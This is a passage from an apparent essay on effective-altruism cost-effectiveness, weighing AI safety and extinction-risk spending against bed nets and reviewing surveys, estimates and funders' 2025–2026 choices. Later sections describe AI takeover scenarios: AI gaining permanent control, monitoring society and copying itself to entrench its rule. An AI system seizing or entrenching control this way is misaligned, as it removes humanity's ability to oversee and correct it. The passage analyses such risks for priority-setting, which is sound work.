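| Speed-up, end date moves too | The end also comes sooner | −v̄(1 − 1/g)τ |
| Gain | Each year is better by a fixed amount x | xτ |
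| Enhancement | Each year is better by a fixed proportion y | yv̄τ |
| Extinction risk reduction | The chance of survival rises by a proportion z | zv̄τ |

On the total view, a war that permanently halves the population is the opposite of an enhancement, with y at −50%. This is why Alexandrie and Eden can rank it equally with extinction.

Advancements do much worse. If the end date is fixed, reaching every stage a year sooner replaces a year like this one with an extra year like humanity's final year, and this is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. Ord calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, advancing all progress by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable, since a year's advance might take the equivalent of everyone alive working for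 a year.

An advancement can even be harmful. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the case for faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end, a question we know little about. His example is a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery, so discovering it a year earlier removes a year from humanity's history.

A permanent speed-up could be worth far more, but Ord doubts that many speed-ups are permanent. If someone else would have made the same breakthrough later, making it now is only an advancement. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world.

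Starting to settle other galaxies earlier is an enhancement rather than an advancement, because it brings extra galaxies within reach, and these add a fixed proportion to everything that follows. Its value therefore scales with the size of the future, as the value of reducing extinction risk does. But the proportion is so small that starting a year earlier is worth only as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in five billion.

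We can put a rough price on this. If a year's advance costs a year of world output, about $96 trillion, then gaining 1% of the future costs $5 × 10^21 at that rate. This is nearly a million times the price implied by Greaves and MacAskill's biosecurity estimate. To match biosecurity, a year's advance would have to cost about $110 million. (The break-even price could be higher. Ord suggests that a civilisation spreading through space might grow with the cube of time. If it grew like that for a billion years and then ended on a fixed date, a year's advance would be worth 20 times as much, and the break-even price would be about $2 billion.)

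A programme aimed only at spaceflight wouldn't need to advance everything else, so $110 million isn't obviously too little. But the programme's effect would have to last until the first ships leave for other galaxies. If people wait for better ships, or until they are confident that leaving is safe, rockets built today won't change the departure date.

It might be worth delaying departure to build faster ships. Reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so ships that are 1% faster reach 3% more galaxies, which is worth as much as leaving 150 million years earlier. Here too, funding today helps only if it changes the speed that people eventually achieve, which it wouldn't if later engineers would have found the best design anyway.

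The long-term value ratio is a poor guide to these options because it assumes that policymakers already fund them. Suppose a space programme brings expansion forward by a year and saves one life today. It adds 2 × 10^-10 of the future and saves 1.25 × 10^-10 of the current population, so its ratio is 1.6. But nobody who counted only current lives would fund it.

### Small chances of enormous futures

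Size-weighting can make our funding priorities depend mostly on an unlikely future, and many people distrust it for that reason. The 10% chance in the first example above isn't especially small, so it shouldn't trouble them much, but the worry is more serious for larger futures. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* cites later estimates by Bostrom of at least 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 if digital people are possible. If someone expects 10^35 lives but allows a 10^-20 chance of 10^58, the larger future gets 99.9% of the weight.

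A theory is fanatical if it always prefers some tiny chance of an enormous good to a modest good that is certain. Fanaticism is difficult to avoid. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years and is slightly less reliable again. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket gives 10^50,000 years and the chance that it works is below 10^-21.

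Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless, because they give up a sure thing for almost no chance of anything. Someone who stops is timid, because at some point they refuse a vastly greater reward to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to hold that every ticket is better than the one before, yet the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these three flaws.

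Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks that accepting fanaticism is the least bad option. One of his arguments is that rejecting it can make our decisions depend on things we can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. For example, if there is a ceiling on the total value of history, how much another trillion lives would add depends on how close history already is to that ceiling. A funder deciding whether to prevent extinction would then need to know how well the 120 billion people already born have lived. Counting only future lives would remove this dependence on the past. But *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, also gives the example of events in distant galaxies, and some of those are still to come, so they would still count.

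The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the choice altogether. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he treats decision theory as a tool we may stop using when it leads to paradox or bad results, as it does when values are huge. This is a reasonable basis for distrusting a calculation with 10^58 in it. But it doesn't help a funder choose between preventing extinction and preventing a smaller war, since both affect the same enormous future.

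Suppose the funder rejects fanaticism and caps the value of any future at 100 times the value of the low-fertility one. In the first example, the low-fertility future then has a weight of 0.9 and the resource-limited future has a weight of 10, so the combined ratio is about 0.08. Preventing extinction is still about 12 times as good as preventing a smaller catastrophe. With a cap of 10 times, it is only about twice as good. A cap weakens the astronomical waste argument a great deal, but it has to be very low before preventing extinction and preventing a smaller catastrophe are roughly equal in value.

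Another option is to ignore tiny probabilities, but the effect depends heavily on which probabilities we ignore. Ignoring every future with less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening would not affect the 10% future. Ignoring every action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference would rule out most donations to prevent extinction, along with many ordinary good deeds, such as voting in a large election. It would also give odd results for groups. If each of a thousand donors lowers the risk of extinction by half a millionth, none of them has a reason to give under this rule, although together they lower the risk by one in 2,000.

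### If others would settle the galaxies instead

Human extinction wastes the reachable universe only if nobody else would use it. On the total view, it doesn't matter whose lives they are, so if another civilisation would fill most of the same galaxies with lives as good as ours, our extinction would be a much smaller loss.

S. Jay Olson calculates how common such civilisations might be in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015). In one set of scenarios, he assumes that humanity appeared at about the average time. If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, about 0.00015 new ones appear per cubic billion light-years every billion years. Humanity could reach some 2,350 cubic billion light-years at that speed, so a rival would appear inside our region about once every three billion years, and others would arrive from outside. We would need 30 billion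 years to get to half of the galaxies within reach, so others would probably get to many of them first.

If humanity is unusually early, rivals are much rarer than this. Astronomy doesn't settle how rare they are. If civilisations spread at half the speed of light, Olson's scenario predicts only 0.24 that we could see, so seeing none is unsurprising. Fast expanders are hard to spot because, as Ord explains, a civilisation spreading at that speed is already halfway here when its first light arrives. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the scenario predicts about 35 visible civilisations, so a thorough search that found none would count against it.

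Humanity would also lose more territory by starting late if it had rivals. Two civilisations expanding at the same speed meet halfway, and one that starts a century late loses half the distance it would have covered in that time. At half the speed of light, this moves the border by 25 light-years. With borders a billion light-years away on every side, humanity would lose about 7.5 × 10^-8 of its territory, nearly four times what it would lose to the expansion of space. But these galaxies would not be wasted, because the neighbours would settle them.

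Even if others would replace 99% of what humanity leaves behind, preventing extinction would still be at least 250,000 times as good as preventing the war that delays expansion by a century, because 1% of the future in space would still be lost. If others would also replace 99% of the galaxies we lose because of the war, both losses shrink equally and preventing extinction remains 25 million times as good. The 99% estimate also assumes that the newcomers' lives would be as good as ours, and we have almost no evidence about that.

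## How much priority AI safety should get

People who work on AI safety try to make advanced AI systems do what humans intend, and to persuade companies and governments to build them carefully. The money for this work could instead buy bed nets, which may also have lasting effects on population. Which does more good depends mostly on how much $1 billion of safety work would lower the risk of extinction. Nobody knows that, but we can calculate how much it would have to lower the risk to do more good than bed nets.

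### The break-even for $1 billion

Alexandrie and Eden's package of bed nets and capital adds one person for every $45,000 spent, so $1 billion adds about 22,000 people to a world of eight billion. If the effect on population lasts, this is worth as much as cutting the probability of extinction by about 3 in a million.

Bed nets alone are harder for AI safety to beat. In the social determinants model, wealth doesn't affect births, so there is no reason to buy the capital. At $5,000 per life, spending $1 billion on bed nets adds 200,000 people. To match that, the same amount spent on AI safety has to cut extinction risk by 25 in a million. The figure is the same for a funder who counts only people alive today, because 200,000 is still 25 in a million of eight billion.

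Both figures assume that saving a child doesn't lead parents to have fewer children. If parents have one fewer child for every two saved, the break-even against nets falls to 12.5 in a million, and if they have four fewer for every five saved, to 5 in a million. In a Malthusian world, it falls almost to zero. If the effect of the nets fades over 200 years and humanity lasts a million years, safety work has to cut the risk by only 2.5 in a billion to break even.

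Alexandrie and Eden find that their package adds about a thousand times as many lives per dollar as preventing extinction. But they compare it only with Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for asteroids and biosecurity, and the biosecurity estimate implies that $1 billion lowers the risk by just 2 in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill call that estimate very conservative. It is based on spending $250 billion, which is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost and would go to improving health systems in general rather than to measures aimed at preventing extinction.

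The comparison leaves out the same paper's estimate for AI. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and they think $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert it in at least 1% of cases. That lowers the risk by 10 in a million, over 5,000 times as much as the same money spent on biosecurity. With 10^24 future lives, $100 spent on AI safety is worth a trillion lives, compared with 275 billion for the package. The package therefore trails AI safety by nearly four to one, though it led biosecurity by a factor of a thousand. In the social determinants model, nets alone would still be worth 2.5 times as much as AI safety.

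### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Shulman and Thornley, and Greaves and MacAskill, cite most of the estimates in the table. The last estimate comes from a survey of attendees at a summit on existential security.

| Who gave the estimate | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks (median) | 2008 | Human extinction caused by superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% |
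| 352 AI researchers (median) | 2018 | Existential catastrophe from human-level AI | 5% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI before 2070 | Over 10% |
| Machine learning researchers (median) | 2022 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment because of AI | 5% |
| 59 summit attendees (median) | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

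These estimates are all judgements. Ord, for example, multiplies a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley warn that in one earlier survey, researchers' answers shifted implausibly when the questions were reworded slightly.

The highest figure comes from the least representative group. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objects that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of views and, before asking their opinion, gave them memos to read that promoted preventing AI takeover as a priority. But the concern extends well beyond this group. In a wider 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

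Only the 2008 figure is for extinction alone. The others also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so using them as extinction probabilities overstates the risk of extinction by an unknown amount.

### What would the money buy?

The reduction in risk equals the original risk multiplied by the share that the money removes. The table gives the share that $1 billion must remove to break even.

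| Risk of AI catastrophe | Share to remove to match the package | Share to remove to match nets alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.028% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.0028% | 0.025% |
| 25% | 0.0011% | 0.01% |

If the risk is 10%, $1 billion of safety work has to remove only one part in 4,000 of it to match bed nets. That seems achievable, but there is hardly any evidence to test this. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their estimate, though they chose cautious values for both of its inputs.

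Shulman and Thornley think AI safety and governance might cost the United States up to $10 billion over a decade, as part of their $400 billion programme. Their best guess is that the whole programme would cut catastrophic risk by half a percentage point, an average of 12.5 in a million per $1 billion. But on the figures they use, AI accounts for 10 of the 18 percentage points of risk that the programme addresses. If it also accounts for that share of the benefits, each $1 billion spent on AI cuts the risk by about 280 in a million. Benjamin Todd estimates that reducing extinction risk in general costs $100 billion per percentage point, or 100 in a million per $1 billion.

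These estimates differ by a factor of nearly 30, and nobody derived any of them from the results of past safety work. That would be hard, because we can't observe the catastrophes that a research grant prevented. Some of the money could even do harm, for instance if safety research made powerful systems easier to sell before anyone knew how to control them.

The first $1 billion spent on AI safety also achieves more than the next. In their 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill said that neglect was crucial to their argument, and that the only major foundation focused on AI risk (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving) spent under $30 million a year on it. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety alone came to $157 million in 2025. Returns may not have fallen as much as this suggests. According to the same letter, more capable AI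 systems have made experimental safety research more tractable, so there are more useful projects to fund.

Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks $1 billion would remove between 0.1% and 1% of it, should expect AI safety to do 4 to 40 times as much good as bed nets, even if the nets' effect on population lasted forever. That is a strong reason to give AI safety more money, but the advantage is much smaller than the astronomical waste argument implies. A funder who thinks the work is a hundred times less effective than this should buy nets instead.

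### The case without a vast future

Spending on AI safety can look like good value even without 10^24 future lives. If low fertility continues and only 30 billion more people are born, 38 billion lives are at stake, including the eight billion people alive now. If spending $1 billion then cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it saves 380,000 lives in expectation, at about $2,600 each.

This looks better than the $5,000 per life for bed nets, but it includes future people and the figure for nets does not. If the nets' effect on population lasts, each life they save leads to 4.75 lives in total, including the person saved, so nets cost about $1,050 per life. If we count only people alive now, AI safety costs $12,500 per life and nets cost $5,000.

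If we ignore the far future, AI safety also has to compete with measures against disasters that humanity would probably survive. The online essay *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* puts the cost of preventing nuclear war at $1,250 per life. It assumes a 40% chance of a war that would kill five billion people on average, and that $25 billion would remove 1% of the risk. The $25 billion figure comes from biosecurity, since the essay has no figure for nuclear war. Greaves and MacAskill use $250 billion for the same 1% cut in biological risk, and with that figure, preventing nuclear war would also cost $12,500 per life. We have too little evidence about what AI safety work or nuclear war prevention achieves to say which saves present lives more cheaply.

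Governments can justify spending on safety much more easily than philanthropists can. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. American agencies routinely spend millions of dollars to save one life on the roads. By that standard, and on Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, $1 billion of safety work is worth its cost to Americans if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 1.5 in a million. In their calculation, about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

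This break-even is far lower than the 25 in a million for bed nets because the American government can't save Americans for $5,000 each. A charitable foundation can help people in any country, so it can save lives at that price. The same AI project can therefore be worth funding for the government but not for the foundation. At 10 in a million, for example, the project would give Americans benefits worth over six times its cost, but spending the money on nets would save more people.

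The benefits might not come this soon. Shulman and Thornley spread the risk evenly over the century, but they acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away. That would lower the value of protection over the next ten years, though not of research that remains useful later. Since then, the evidence has moved towards earlier dates. Coefficient Giving's CEO, who was at first sceptical about work on AI risk, writes in the 2026 letter that people who expected rapid progress have predicted events much more accurately than he has.

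Economists have also asked how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare people's welfare in several futures, from enormous abundance to extinction after an AI takeover. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety. If society can't eliminate the risk, it may be better off not building AI that poses it. That last conclusion depends on a limit to how good abundance can make a person's life. Without a limit, the gains from abundance can outweigh the chance of extinction, although society should still be willing to pay a lot for safety.

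They conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety. But a high willingness to pay shows only that removing the risk would be worth a great deal, not that an extra $1 billion would remove much of it. Funders lack an estimate of how much risk that money would remove.

An earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), suggests why societies might underinvest in preventing extinction. Having children partly protects a family line against the death of any one person, but not against extinction. In the paper's model, a family of constant size therefore discounts the future at exactly the annual extinction risk, M, and gives weight (1 − M)^t to what happens t years from now. If people come to believe that M is 1% rather than 0.1%, the weight they give to life in 50 years falls from 95% to 61%, and they become less willing to invest in the future, including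 in preventing extinction. The effect may be smaller for safety work than for other investments, because when the risk is higher, there is also more of it for safety work to remove.

### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

The possible forms of an AI catastrophe differ more in their long-term value ratios than any wars or pandemics do. The table uses invented death tolls and measures the future by its total value, which depends on how well people live as well as how many there are.

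| What happens | Share of people killed now | Share of the future's value lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing of value follows | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| AI helps someone make a pandemic, and the population never recovers | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| The same pandemic, but the population recovers quickly in a long future | 50% | Almost none | Almost 0 |
| AI takes control permanently, and few people die | 1% | 90% | 90 |
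| AI kills everyone, and its successors live equally good lives | 100% | Almost none | Almost 0 |

A pandemic designed with AI's help is still a pure population shock, so whether preventing it is as valuable as preventing extinction depends on the population model. AI's involvement changes how likely the pandemic is but doesn't affect births afterwards.

Permanent loss of control could score far above 1, and it could come about without violence and with hardly any deaths. Growiec and Prettner argue that companies and governments will hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and that those who refuse will fall behind. Since software can be copied onto any available hardware, they expect one system eventually to dominate the rest. They also expect the loss of control to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

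The 90 in the table is not a guide to value for money, though. The ratio assumes that policymakers have balanced their spending, and a government that counted deaths would have little reason to prevent a bloodless takeover. Suppose $1 billion lowers the chance of one that kills 1% of people by 10 in a million. It saves 33 American lives in expectation, at $30 million each, which is more than American agencies pay. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore supports spending on AI disasters that kill billions, but if it counts only deaths, it misses the kind of AI catastrophe with the highest ratio. (It could include what people would pay to stay in control of their own societies, which might be a lot.)

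A funder who cares about the far future can more simply drop the ratio and multiply the fall in probability by the share of the future at stake. Averting the takeover in the table is worth 90% as much as averting extinction, whatever the death toll. That figure assumes the takeover is permanent. If people regained control after 10,000 years and humanity lasted a million years, humanity would lose only about 1% of its future.

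Greaves and MacAskill explain how control could become permanent. A ruling AI could monitor all of society and copy itself indefinitely, so it would never grow old or need a successor with different views. They also worry that a person could gain lasting control. If an authoritarian country developed superintelligent AI first, its leader could use AI police and armies to end all opposition, then pass power to an AI system with the leader's goals.

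### If AI successors' lives count

In the standard account of an AI takeover, the AI settles the stars in pursuit of its goals. The future may then hold at least as many minds as it would under human control. Greaves and MacAskill think such minds could well be conscious and have moral status. On the total view, their lives would count as much as ours.

If the future after an AI takeover is worth x times what it would have been worth with people in control, preventing the takeover gains 1 − x of that value. If the AIs feel nothing and no people remain, x is 0 and a takeover is as bad as extinction. If the AIs live as well as people would have, x is 1 and there is no long-run loss, though the deaths of people alive now could still be terrible. If the AIs suffer, x is below 0 and the takeover is worse than extinction.

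On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending $1 billion gains 10 × (1 − x) millionths of the future. This beats the $45,000 package if x is below about 0.72. It beats nets alone in the social determinants model only if x is below −1.5, which means the future would have to contain much more suffering than a human future would contain happiness.

Nobody can measure x, but that uncertainty only slightly weakens the case for safety. Suppose there's a 50% chance that the AIs feel nothing, a 30% chance that their lives are as good as ours would have been, and a 20% chance that their lives are as bad as ours would have been good. The expected value of x is then 0.1, and preventing a takeover is still worth 90% as much as it would be if AI minds never counted. A funder would need to be fairly confident that AI successors would flourish for their welfare to change the priority of safety much. Growiec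 and Prettner avoid the question by judging every future from a human point of view.

Digital minds also weaken the case for alternatives to AI safety. Saving a child with a bed net might permanently raise the number of humans, but it wouldn't affect how many copies of a digital mind people or machines choose to run. If humans make up 1% of expected future lives, the break-even against nets falls from 25 in a million to 0.25 in a million, well below every estimate for AI safety above. Anyone whose estimate of AI risk is high because they expect transformative AI soon should also doubt that today's fertility patterns will determine population indefinitely, and therefore that the effect of nets will last.

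### Survival or a better future?

William MacAskill, who co-wrote the AI estimate, has since argued in his essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that improving the quality of the future deserves more weight than ensuring survival. A simple calculation shows why this view is attractive. The expected value of the future is S × Q, where S is the probability that humanity survives and Q is the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best achievable.

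Suppose the chance of survival, S, is 75%, and the value of the future if we survive, Q, is 30% of the best achievable. The expected value is then 22.5% of the best achievable. Removing all extinction risk would raise it to 30%, while making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 75%, a gain seven times as large. A one-percentage-point increase in Q also adds 2.5 times as much as the same increase in S. The conclusion depends on Q being lower than S. An optimist who expects survivors to build something close to the best possible world should care more about survival.

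Working on a larger problem isn't necessarily a better use of money. In an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), one participant suggested that more people want to prevent extinction than want to change humanity's long-term values, which makes preventing extinction more tractable but changing values more neglected. MacAskill agreed, and pointed out that Americans are willing to pay an enormous amount to avoid extinction. At his figure of about $10 million per life, removing a 0.1% chance that everyone dies would be worth $3.3 trillion to them. But governments spend far less than that, so for now preventing extinction is neglected too.

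It's also harder to know what would raise Q permanently. AI may be the best opportunity, since whoever controls the most powerful systems could shape the future for as long as those systems last. But research that makes AI obedient may not help much by itself, because a perfectly obedient AI would also serve a dictator and could make the dictatorship permanent. Preventing that takes work on who controls AI and how they use it, which Greaves and MacAskill list under policy, separately from technical research.

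They also point out that improving a future that will happen anyway avoids some of the ethical disputes about extinction. On many person-affecting views, it is no loss if people never exist, but it can still matter that a large future population lives well rather than badly. Even someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, and so sees no benefit in prolonging it, has a reason to make it less bad. Alexandrie and Eden's comparison leaves out this part of the case for AI safety because it covers only interventions that do good by changing how many people live.

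### What large funders did in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, which funds both AI safety and global health, shows how one large funder has handled the choice. It directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to the CEO's letter. A broader category that also includes security and training people for the field received $168 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. GiveWell, whose grants go to global health and development, committed $418 million from all its donors in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

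Coefficient Giving first set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, which GiveWell reported would probably be a little over 10% of Coefficient's giving for the year. In July, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced nearly six times as much. So in a year when Coefficient's leaders thought transformative AI might be close, the largest increase they announced for any one recipient's recommendations went to global health, though they describe it as a one-off.

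Their main reason is that they expect global health to receive much more money in later years, from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and from other donors. Lives are cheaper to save now, before that money arrives, and charities need time to grow to use it well. This reason is unrelated to the size of the future. The expected money may never come, because much of it depends on very volatile assets.

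AI is a secondary reason. Coefficient expects that if people develop transformative AI safely, the world will become so much richer that it needs less aid, so a fixed budget for global health does more good if spent soon. The prospect of powerful AI has therefore led Coefficient to spend faster on health as well as on AI safety. It is also funding a programme of $10–30 million to help make sure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

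Coefficient says it tries to equalise what an extra dollar achieves within causes and sometimes between them. As its health budget has grown, it has raised the most it will pay for a year of healthy life from about $50 to about $100. If people alive today have an average of 40 healthy years left, they would lose 320 billion healthy years in an extinction. Counting only those people, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 31 in a million to match health grants at the new limit, down from about 62 in a million at the old one. When health funders accept less cost-effective grants, AI safety becomes relatively more attractive, even if the risk hasn't changed.

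Money may not be the main limit on AI safety. The March 2026 letter warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because its staff must split their time between expanding existing groups and creating new ones. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an online post by a Coefficient grantmaker, says that hiring one fewer person usually leaves millions of dollars unspent in an account for another year. If so, an extra $1 billion in that account would do much less than the estimates above suggest, and a donor who could find and assess good projects independently would achieve more than one who only added money to the account.
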